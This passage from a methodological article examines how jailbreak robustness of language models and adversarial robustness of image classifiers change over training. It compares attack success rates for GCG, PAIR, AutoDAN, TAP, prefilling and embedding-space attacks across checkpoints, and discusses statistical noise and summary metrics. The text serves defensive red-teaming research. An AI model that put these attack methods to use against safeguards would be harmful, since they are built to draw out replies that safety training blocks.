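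The change along the diagonal is the defender's gain against a fixed attacker plus the effect of changing the attacker:

$$R(2,2)-R(1,1)=\underbrace{R(1,2)-R(1,1)}_{+15}+\underbrace{R(2,2)-R(1,2)}_{-15}=0.$$

Changing the attacker first would make the two parts −20 and +20, because defender 2 gains 20 points against attacker 2 but only 15 against attacker 1. The defender's measured improvement depends on the attacker, so a paper should name the attacker it used.

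The GPT-Red result is about columns. If robustness falls down nearly every column, the newest attacker is close to the worst case for any defender, and an old attacker will rarely do better on average. That would rule out most cases like attacker 1 against defender 3. The result doesn't show whether robustness rises along the rows, which someone interested in the defender would want to know.

A full matrix of ten attacker checkpoints against ten defender checkpoints requires 100 evaluations. The last column requires only ten, and it covers the final defender, which is the model people will use.

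A matrix can also show that self-play hasn't settled. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender, so each checkpoint supplies a row and a column. They prove that the defender is safe if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither role can do better by changing its behaviour alone. A harmful response earns the defender a negative reward, so if some prompt still drew one, the attacker would do best by using such prompts, and the defender's expected reward would be negative. But the defender can always get zero by refusing, so it would do better to change, which contradicts the equilibrium.

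"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The ASR would be flat at an equilibrium, but it can also be flat when training hasn't reached one. In the invented example, the training curve is flat, but the newest attacker could do better against defender 3 by reusing the methods of attacker 1, so the run isn't at an equilibrium.

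### Fixed, re-optimised and carried-forward attacks

When there is no trained attacker to save, researchers can choose between three kinds of test.

- Fixed attacks use the same altered inputs at every checkpoint.
- Re-optimised attacks run the same search, with the same budget, afresh against each checkpoint.
- Carried-forward attacks reuse or start from inputs that worked on earlier checkpoints.

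Fixed attacks take little computation and make checkpoints easy to compare, but they can miss weaknesses that appeared after the attacks were written. They may also suit one model better than another. In an early GPT-Red run against nine defenders, attacks found for one defender often failed against the rest. Re-optimised attacks adapt to each checkpoint and, unlike a self-play attacker, don't get extra practice as training goes on. A fresh search can still fail by bad luck, and attacks carried forward from earlier checkpoints can find weaknesses it misses.

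Carrying attacks forward introduces its own bias because the collection grows during training. A late checkpoint faces more attacks than an early one and may look less robust for that reason alone. Running the complete collection against all saved checkpoints after training ensures that each faces the same number of attacks, although each attack may still work best on the checkpoint it came from.

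Even re-optimised attacks that share a name can differ. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) retested a released model whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for PAIR, an attack that rewords requests. The paper's own version of PAIR succeeded on 35% of behaviours. The weights were the same, so every checkpoint in a training run has to be tested with the same version of the attack.

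### Ten rounds of adversarial self-distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues train a language model in rounds. Each round begins with about 228,000 fresh attack attempts on 100 training behaviours. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, then sees the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses, while the model in training sees the attacked version. When the model in training gives a harmful reply, its probabilities $p$ for each next token move towards the teacher's probabilities $q$ by reducing

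$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The model also trains on harmless requests, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's behaviour.

The tests use 100 other behaviours and several attacks. GCG and PAIR run a new search against each checkpoint. Another attack uses a fixed set of 1,024 prompts per behaviour, and the direct test samples 1,000 replies to the unaltered request. The table tracks Llama-3-8B over training. The second column counts successful attempts on the training behaviours, and the other columns give percentage success rates on the test behaviours.

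| Round | Training successes | Fixed prompts | GCG | PAIR | Direct | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,566 | 99 | 59 | 70 | 37 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,856 | 83 | 6 | 21 | 37 | 93 |
| 3 | 88 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 34 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 23 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 |

After round 1, the fixed prompts still succeeded far more often than GCG or PAIR. Re-optimising an attack therefore doesn't guarantee a harder test, particularly when the fixed set is large and varied.

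From round 7 to round 10, the rate at which any attack succeeded doubled from 8% to 16%, while new attacks on the training behaviours almost never succeeded. Results on the training behaviours alone would have suggested that training was complete. Most of the increase came from unaltered requests, to which the model occasionally gave a harmful reply among 1,000 samples.

Further training may not have caused this increase. Each round stops early after five updates in a row without a harmful reply to learn from, and rounds 9 and 10 both stopped at the fifth update. Those two rounds apparently trained only on harmless requests, with a penalty that is zero until the model departs from its starting behaviour. Such training should change the model very little, so part of the increase may be due to sampling chance. The results also come from a single training run.

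Akhondzadeh and colleagues present the Llama model from round 7 as their final one because it had the lowest attack success rate on the test behaviours. Selecting the model this way makes the 8% rate a little optimistic, as early stopping on a test set would. By round 7 the model had also become less helpful, complying with 44% of a set of harmless requests, down from 80%.

### EvoDefense: rounds without training

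*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026; again a different Li) tests a guard model with frozen weights, so a later round is another attempt at the same request rather than a later checkpoint. A small classifier flags suspicious requests, and the guard model rewrites each flagged request as a summary with safety instructions. The protected model answers, and another model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard model rewrites the request again, taking its recent failures into account.

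The attacks in the following comparison are fixed because the researchers prepared them against the unprotected model. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen-7B with different limits on the number of rounds. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack builds its own collection of strategies, and TAP tries several branches of rewordings.

| Rounds allowed | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AutoDAN-Turbo | Average |
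|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

With five rounds, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, or from 14 to 21 of 320 test requests, although the average over the five attacks fell by 1.8 points. Li and colleagues attribute this slight regression to too many rounds, but the design makes that doubtful. The loop ends once an answer scores well enough, so extra rounds can't affect requests whose answers had already reached that score. The classifier also missed 6.2% of these AutoDAN-Turbo requests (about 20), which never entered the loop. Random differences in how the protected model answered those requests could explain much of the change.

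AutoDAN-Turbo could also adapt to the defended model, with up to 20 attempts per request. Its success rate against Qwen-7B with one round of defence was 6.3%, compared with 4.4% for the fixed version. Against the unprotected model, the adaptive version succeeded less often than the fixed one, at 30.5% compared with 39.7%. The adaptive search was therefore probably the weaker of the two, and a stronger one might have widened the gap on the defended model.

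In one experiment that does change the weights, the researchers first trained the defence on GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, then trained it further on TAP. For Gemini 3 Flash, TAP's success rate fell from 10.3% to 3.1%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. For GPT-5, AutoDAN-Turbo's stayed at 0.9%. Unlike the classifiers trained only on the newest attack, this defence showed no loss of robustness to AutoDAN-Turbo, though it has had only one round of further training.

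## Repeated runs: telling a loss from noise

Some late losses are only a few points in a single run. For example, the self-distilled Llama model's robustness fell from 92% to 84% between rounds 7 and 10. A measured change like this combines any real change in the model with variation from four sources.

- The test inputs are a sample, and another set of prompts or pictures would give a different figure.
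- The attack involves chance, since a search may start from a lucky point and a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.
- The judge makes mistakes.
- The training seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, affects the initial weights and the order of the examples. Another seed therefore gives a different model.

Someone who plans to release a checkpoint only needs to know whether the run that produced it lost robustness, so other seeds don't matter. Showing that a training method causes late losses requires several runs.

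### The gap in a run that lost nothing

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that someone could have written. If a share $\bar s$ of $n$ independent prompts succeed, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}.$$

With 200 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Most safety benchmarks have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), and few papers report the uncertainty.

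The best-minus-final gap exaggerates this noise. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints whose true robustness is always 50%, each measured with an independent, roughly normal error. The final value is right on average, but the best value is the luckiest of 20 measurements. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the expected gap is

$$1.87\times 3.54\approx 6.6\ \text{points},$$

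although the model lost nothing. With 100 checkpoints it would be 8.9 points. The expected maximum drawdown is larger still. It lies between 6.6 points and 13.2, the average distance between the highest and lowest of 20 measurements.

Large test sets mostly avoid this problem. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most 0.5 points, so even across 200 independent measurements, the average gap between the best and the last would be only 1.4 points. Sampling error can't explain the 8.2-point drop that Rice and colleagues measured.

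### Reusing the same prompts

Researchers usually attack every checkpoint with the same prompts, which makes the errors less independent. If the prompts are unusually hard to defend against, every checkpoint looks worse, but the differences between checkpoints hardly change.

To work out how much this helps, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score $A$ into two parts:

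$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(A)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\varepsilon$ is the randomness in the answer. The first part is question noise, which arises because some questions are harder than others. The second is answer noise, which arises because the model gives different answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Question noise is then 1/12 and answer noise is 1/6, so answer noise makes up two thirds of the total.

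If the flat run above reused its 200 prompts under these conditions, only the answer noise would differ between checkpoints. The expected gap would shrink from 6.6 points to $6.6\times\sqrt{2/3}\approx 5.4$, and averaging four replies to each prompt would halve it to 2.7. But these estimates hold only if each prompt keeps the same chance of success throughout. In a real run, some prompts become more effective and others less, which can widen the gap even if average robustness stays constant.

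Reusing prompts also makes a curve look more certain than it is. Wang points out that a training curve on fixed questions shows none of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. A smooth decline on 200 prompts is good evidence about those prompts, but the decline may be larger or smaller on other harmful requests.

### Counting the prompts that changed

McNemar's test is a paired test that compares two checkpoints on the same prompts. It drops prompts with the same outcome at both checkpoints, because they don't show which one is more robust. Suppose $b$ prompts became successful attacks and $c$ stopped being successful. If neither checkpoint is more robust, each of these prompts was equally likely to change in either direction. The p-value is the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$ did.

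In the self-distillation experiment, at least one attack succeeded on 8 of 100 test behaviours after round 7 and on 16 after round 10. Very different sets of changes could produce these totals.

| Broken after both rounds | Newly broken | No longer broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 0.15 |

The same 8-point loss is fairly strong evidence if every change went in the same direction, but weak evidence if a third of them went the other way. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two success rates. All three p-values are also too small, because the researchers picked round 7 for having the lowest success rate.

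The test assumes the prompts are independent, and often they aren't. One set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts in HarmBench, for example, combines 300 requests with 91 templates. If training weakens the defence against one template, the results for many prompts change together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups, and found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the usual ones.

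### Randomness in attacks and judges

As with single inputs, testing the same model twice shows how much of a change is noise. Kaplan's study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access for itself, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

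The same null test works for a whole trajectory. A researcher can attack one checkpoint 20 times with different random numbers, treat the results as if they came from 20 checkpoints, and calculate the best-minus-final gap. Repeating this shows how large a gap the attack's randomness alone can produce.

Changes in the attack's software can cause systematic differences in results that look like a change in the model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model with several reasonable combinations of chat format, token filter and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, so a software update halfway through a training run could produce a false loss of robustness or hide a real one.

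Judge error is harder to detect by repetition. When Kaplan's classifier labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time and contributed only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons. But a judge can repeat the same mistake every time, and its mistakes distort the comparison if training has changed how the model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety judge missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful replies when only their style changed. If half the attacks truly succeeded, a 24-point increase would lower the measured success rate by 12 points, and the later checkpoint would look more robust than it is.

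*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on about 6,600 replies to attacks. On balanced sets of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample makes them look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful and so left out the plain refusals that judges easily recognise.

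The paper corrects the measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. Suppose the measured rate is 30% at two checkpoints, but precision is 90% at the earlier one and 60% at the later one. The corrected rates are 27% and 18%, so the flat curve hid an improvement. The correction doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed, so it helps to have people check some negative verdicts too.

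### Identical training, different jailbreaks

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much robustness depends on the training seed. They started from 75 small language models with 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 mixtures of text, or data recipes, using three seeds per recipe. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models.

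They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated the share of each prompt's replies that were not refusals. Correlating these rates between two models shows whether the same prompts break both. The correlations in the table are corrected for the noise from using only 20 replies per prompt. The last column covers pairs of attack templates whose rates differed by 10 to 20 points on one model, and gives the share of pairs whose order reversed on the other model.

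| What the two models share | Correlation | Same best template | Leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 27% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 26.6% |

Which jailbreaks work therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Even when the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844, presumably because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic grew during training.

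Models also varied in how often they broke. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average attack success rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, although the intervals around these shares are wide. The standard error of a recipe's estimated average was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 with three pretraining runs.

This is the spread between finished models, not the noise between checkpoints of one run. It matters most when comparing training methods. If two methods both had this spread, the difference between one run of each would have a standard error of 4.9 points, however many prompts the researcher used. Repeating only the safety training would underestimate the spread for a method that includes pretraining.

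The absolute success rates are unreliable because the judge often failed to recognise refusals. The average was 52.8% by the judge's labels, but 27.8% after a check against human labels. The main finding doesn't seem to depend on the judge's errors. In a smaller test with human labels on four models, those from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than those from different runs.

It helps to calculate a late loss within each run before averaging across runs. Suppose robustness falls by 6, 8 and 10 points between epochs 105 and 200 in three runs. Consistent differences in robustness between the runs don't affect these falls. The mean fall is 8 points with a standard error of 1.2, and with only three runs the 95% interval is about 3 to 13. The two epochs should be the same in every run and fixed in advance, because a loss measured from each run's own best checkpoint can't be negative.

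### A hundred seeds per setting

Three runs give little information about rare failures. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds, for 18,600 training runs in all. They trained image classifiers and time-series forecasting models. They use "robustness" to mean that performance varies little between seeds, not that a model resists attack.

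The results often didn't follow a normal distribution, especially in forecasting, where unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. For image classifiers, average performance did not predict how consistent the results were. A mean and standard deviation from a few runs can therefore miss an occasional very bad run.

The number of runs matters in single-step adversarial training, where some runs collapse and others don't. If 5% of runs collapsed, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no collapse in three runs. Half of Pan's runs without the weight reset collapsed, and none of the four with it did. If the reset did nothing, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no collapse in four runs. The result is encouraging, but more seeds would make it much more convincing.

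### Confirming the best checkpoint

In the flat run above, the best checkpoint looks 6.6 points more robust than it is because it was chosen for its high score. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts, then attacking both it and the last checkpoint with another set, removes this bias. If the run lost no robustness, the gap between them on the second set will be zero on average and often negative. Rice and colleagues chose their early-stopping checkpoint on held-out images for a similar reason.

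Kaplan's study shows how an effect selected for closer study can shrink when it is measured again. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the score for one of them by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that behaviour partly because the change was so clear, and wrote new questions for it. On those questions, the drop was 12 points. The two results don't conflict, because the first estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points.

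New replies to the same prompts only partly guard against chance results. Chang and colleagues used half of a model's replies to find the prompts that most often broke it and the other half to score those prompts. This keeps lucky replies in the first half from distorting the score, but the result still applies only to those prompts.

The confirmation set has to be large enough to detect the loss. A change must be at least about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. A test on Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 5-point fall from around 50% takes about 1,570 prompts per checkpoint if the comparison ignores the pairing of prompts across checkpoints. A paired test needs about 310 if only 10% of prompts change outcome.

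Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new safety dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. The same division would work here if researchers confirmed the result on prompts they had not used to choose the checkpoint.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. If robustness didn't change between checkpoints, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten significant differences by chance. Testing each of ten classes or five attacks separately multiplies the expected number of false positives.

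The library *evalci* (2026) compares every pair of models and offers two corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts the results before it. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the accepted results to 5%.

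Holm's method suits a claim that a particular class lost robustness, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for changes to investigate further. Both make small losses harder to detect, so it is better to choose one main comparison before training, such as the checkpoint just after a learning-rate cut against the final checkpoint. That comparison needs no correction, and the others can count as exploratory.

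### What smoothing gains and hides

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise that differs between them. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. If the noise had been independent between checkpoints, the increase would have been slightly larger, a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$. Wang measured correct answers, so the benefit for attack success rates could be different.

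In the flat run with 20 independent measurements, averaging them in four blocks of five lowers the expected gap from 6.6 points to 1.6. But averaging also shrinks brief, real changes. A 30-point drop at one checkpoint becomes 6 points in a five-checkpoint average, and a median of the five can hide it completely. The drop shrinks just as much when it comes at the last checkpoint, which is the one people will use. Smoothing also lowers a narrow peak, which makes a later decline look smaller.

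Smoothing doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, which all the checkpoints share. A researcher can measure one checkpoint more precisely, without mixing in its neighbours' results, by attacking it several times and averaging the results. This takes more computation, so it makes most sense for the last checkpoint and the apparent best one. A plot should show the unsmoothed points alongside the smoothed curve.

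### Cheap attacks often, strong attacks rarely

Strong attacks on language models take so much computation that few researchers can run them at every checkpoint. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether quick attacks could predict the results of slow ones. They combined six attack methods, which together tried 727 versions of each harmful request, and counted the request as successful if any version worked. They ran this on 33 open models with 300 requests and compared the success rates with those of three proxies:

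- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged.
- Prefilling writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue.
- Embedding-space attacks adjust the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one H100 GPU. Embedding-space attacks took about 5 seconds, and the other two proxies took about 1 second.

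Across model families, direct prompting gave the best ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It was a poor guide to the actual success rate, because it usually succeeded less than 5% of the time unless a model had almost no resistance to the full attack. It also needed at least 50 requests. If a model complies with 1% of direct requests, 50 requests will produce no successes 61% of the time, while 300 will produce none only 5% of the time.

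The researchers also varied the length of circuit breaking, a safety fine-tuning method that trains a model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers, from 1 to 300 training steps. All three proxies broadly followed the full attack. The correlations were also high for adversarial training, but the researchers compared only four checkpoints. A proxy would rank four checkpoints in the same order as the full attack by chance one time in 24, and a proxy can follow a large early improvement while missing a smaller late decline.

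The full attack also counts as successful if any of its methods works, so these results don't show whether a proxy would detect a loss of robustness to only one method. SafeRL became less robust to GCG but more robust to PAIR, and no single proxy score could show both changes. In the FGSM runs, measured robustness to the low-compute attack rose while real robustness collapsed.

A proxy is therefore better for choosing which checkpoints to test with the full attack than for ruling out a loss of robustness. With 300 requests, the full attack takes about 144 GPU-hours per checkpoint, or nearly 2,900 for 20 checkpoints. Direct prompting at all 20 takes less than two GPU-hours, and running the full attack at three of them adds about 430. Those three should include the last checkpoint, and the one with the highest robustness on the proxy is another good choice. The third should be fixed before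 training so that its selection doesn't depend on the proxy.

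## Which summary numbers reveal the losses

Even with reliable measurements, researchers have to choose which numbers to report. Researchers in reinforcement learning face a similar problem because performance often swings widely within a single run. Chan and colleagues designed a set of reliability measures for that field, three of which describe what happens during one run.

### Fluctuation, sudden falls and long declines

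Two of the measures use the change in performance from one checkpoint to the next. For robustness, the change per unit of time is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{R(t_i)-R(t_{i-1})}{t_i-t_{i-1}}.$$

To measure fluctuation, Chan and colleagues calculate the interquartile range of the changes within a sliding window, which is the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles:

$$S_i=Q_{75}(\Delta_{i-w+1},\dots,\Delta_i)-Q_{25}(\Delta_{i-w+1},\dots,\Delta_i),$$

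where $w$ is the number of changes in the window. They use changes instead of the performance values themselves so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. This step is called detrending.

For sudden falls, they use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst tail of a set of results:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X\leq \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big].$$

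Here $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of results from the rest. With 200 changes and $\alpha=0.05$, CVaR is the average of the ten worst changes.

For long declines, they apply CVaR to the drawdowns. In this sign convention a larger drawdown is worse, so the worst tail contains the largest values.

The two invented runs from the first section show how the measures differ. Run A rises and levels off at 50%, while run B peaks at 56% and falls to 22%.

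| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of the last five changes | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the three worst changes | 0 | −9.3 |
| Average of the two largest drawdowns | 0 | 29 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 34 |

The fluctuation measure is the least useful for detecting late losses. If run B had lost 8 points at each of its last five steps, the interquartile range would be zero, because all five changes would be the same. The measure can also miss a single collapse, because one extreme change in a long window falls outside the middle half of the changes. It works better for unstable runs, such as the one in which Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images and robustness fluctuated late in training.

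CVaR on the changes can detect a collapse, but it understates the size. Suppose robustness is measured after each of 200 epochs and falls from 45% to zero in one of them. If the next nine worst changes are −1 point each, the average of the ten worst is only −5.4 points. CVaR would miss a gradual decline of 8 points over 95 epochs, because the decline averages less than a tenth of a point per epoch, too little to distinguish from noise.

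CVaR on drawdown detects both the collapse and the gradual decline. If the collapse comes at epoch 180 and lasts, the ten largest drawdowns are all about 45 points. After the gradual decline, they are about 8. But if the collapse comes at epoch 199, only the last two checkpoints have a large drawdown, and the average of the ten largest could be as low as 9. The maximum drawdown would still be 45, so it detects very late losses more reliably, although it is noisier.

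### High performance and reliability are different things

Chan and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each combination of algorithm and task. They ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. During training, SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure. After training, both ranked relatively poorly for consistency when the same trained system repeated a task.

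They also compared four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Of the four, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The ranks don't show how much performance each algorithm lost.

An algorithm can also be consistently bad. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained systems to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 runs per setting. One reward function gave −1 only when an attacker controlled every machine in the network. Training with it fluctuated much less than training with more detailed rewards, but on average it produced the worst defenders in their main simulator. (Part of the difference in fluctuation may come from units, because the detailed rewards deduct a point for each captured machine and so cover a wider range.)

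A model whose robust accuracy stays at 5% throughout training has a maximum drawdown of zero, so drawdown can't rank training methods by itself.

### Adapting the measures to robustness

Chan and colleagues divide each measure by the range of performance, taken as the 95th percentile of the run minus its starting value. Rewards in different games have different scales, so some adjustment is necessary. Robust accuracy, however, always lies between 0 and 100%, and dividing by the range can mislead if the model is already robust at the start. In the ImageNet run under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, robustness started at 33.6%, peaked at 37.3% and fell to 14.5%. Dividing the 22.8-point fall by a range of at most 3.7 points gives a loss of more than six times the range. If a model is most robust at the first measurement, the range is zero or negative. Reporting the loss in percentage points avoids both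 problems.

Another of their measures, CVaR across runs, averages the final performance of the worst runs. It suits single-step adversarial training, where most runs may end well and a few collapse. If 19 of 20 runs finish at 45% and one finishes at zero, the median is 45% and the mean is 42.8%. The average of the worst two runs is 22.5%, which makes the collapse much easier to notice.

Bates and colleagues average each run's reward over the last 20% of training. This reduces noise, but a collapse from 45% to zero in the last 2% of training would lower that average by only 4.5 points. They then subtract a mean $\mu$ from each run's average, divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and take the interquartile range across runs. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from those same runs, the division removes most of the spread that the interquartile range is supposed to measure. Runs spread evenly between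 40 and 50 would then get the same score as runs spread evenly between 0 and 100.

To test whether two algorithms differ in reliability, Chan and colleagues use a permutation test. They pool the runs, divide them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The same test can compare the drawdowns of two training methods. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 possible divisions, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five runs of each, there are 252 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.008.

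### Tulu 3 in numbers

The three post-training stages of Tulu 3 are a convenient example because their published values are complete. The table leaves out the base model because it had no robustness that later training could reduce.

| Attack | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Mean | Best | Final | Maximum drawdown | Largest single fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
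| PAIR | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| JailBroken | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

For the template attack, JailBroken, the mean is three times the final value. Someone who saw only the mean would expect the model to withstand 31% of these attacks, but the model that people download withstands 10%. PAIR and JailBroken differ by 4 points in their means and by 11 in their final values.

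The last two columns rank the losses differently. PAIR has the largest fall between two stages, but JailBroken has the largest drawdown, which is split between DPO and RLVR. Looking only for sudden falls would make JailBroken's loss seem about as small as GCG's.

The mean also depends on which checkpoints it includes. Including the base model lowers it to 0.41 for GCG, 0.26 for PAIR and 0.23 for JailBroken, while the other summaries stay the same. A time-weighted mean would require the length of each stage, which the published results don't include.

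Ehghaghi and colleagues give a 95% interval for every success rate, which makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty of the drawdowns. For JailBroken, the interval is ±0.02 after SFT and ±0.01 after RLVR. If the errors are independent, the drawdown is 40 points, plus or minus

$$100\times\sqrt{0.02^2+0.01^2}\approx 2.2.$$

This probably understates the uncertainty about other harmful requests, because ±0.02 is much narrower than the interval expected from a random sample of 200 behaviours. If we treat the behaviours as such a sample and ignore that both checkpoints faced the same ones, the interval widens to about 8 points either way. The loss is clearly real on either calculation. By contrast, the 2-point loss under GCG between DPO and RLVR is smaller than its uncertainty of about 3 points.

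### The earlier cases

A loss is a difference between two checkpoints, so no single level of robustness can show it. A final value of 10% could come from a model that was never robust. But the mean and the final value together can reveal a loss. The best value $B$ can't be lower than the mean $\bar R$, so the best-minus-final gap satisfies

$$G=B-F\geq \bar R-F.$$

If the final value is 21 points below the mean, as with JailBroken, robustness must have fallen by at least 21 points from its peak. A final value above the mean doesn't rule out a loss.

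The following table gives the same summaries for the earlier cases, in per cent. A dash means the summary can't be calculated from the published numbers. The last column lists the summaries that show a loss of more than 2 points. In that column, "mean and final" means that the final value is more than 2 points below the mean.

| Case | Mean | Best | Final | Maximum drawdown | Loss shown by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
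| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | – | 56.8 | 48.6 | at least 8.2 | gap, drawdown |
| FGSM training, tested with PGD | – | at least 38.9 | 0.0 | at least 38.9 | gap, drawdown |
| Mixture of five networks, 100-step attack | – | at least 47.6 | – | at least 2.3 | drawdown |
| Fine-tuning on Caltech-256 | – | about 25 | about 10 | about 15 or more | gap, drawdown |
| Training on attacks in sequence, $\ell_2$ | 63.1 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 24.2 | gap, drawdown |
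| The same, StAdv | 17.9 | 54.5 | 3.9 | 50.6 | mean and final, gap, drawdown |
| The same, average of four attacks | 40.6 | 46.7 | 42.3 | 4.4 | gap, drawdown |
| Tulu 3, JailBroken | 31.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | mean and final, gap, drawdown |
| Qwen3-4B to SafeRL, GCG | 48.5 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 31.0 | mean and final, gap, drawdown |
| The same, average of three attacks | 25.8 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 1.7 | none |
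| OLMo 3 Think, direct requests (SORRY-Bench) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 3.3 | drawdown |
| Self-distilled Llama, any attack | 58.9 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 8.0 | gap, drawdown |
| Continual learning, Split-MiniImagenet (clean accuracy) | – | – | 32.9 | – | minimum on old tasks |

The mean is the number most often missing, because papers on image classifiers tend to print two numbers and plot the rest. Rice and colleagues released their training logs, so a reader could calculate the mean for their runs. The table omits the networks that lost robustness to elastic attacks because the account above gives only the direction of their curves.

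The maximum drawdown shows a loss in every row where it is available except the SafeRL average. This is partly because the cases were chosen for their losses, and the table doesn't show how often drawdown would indicate a loss in a run that had none.

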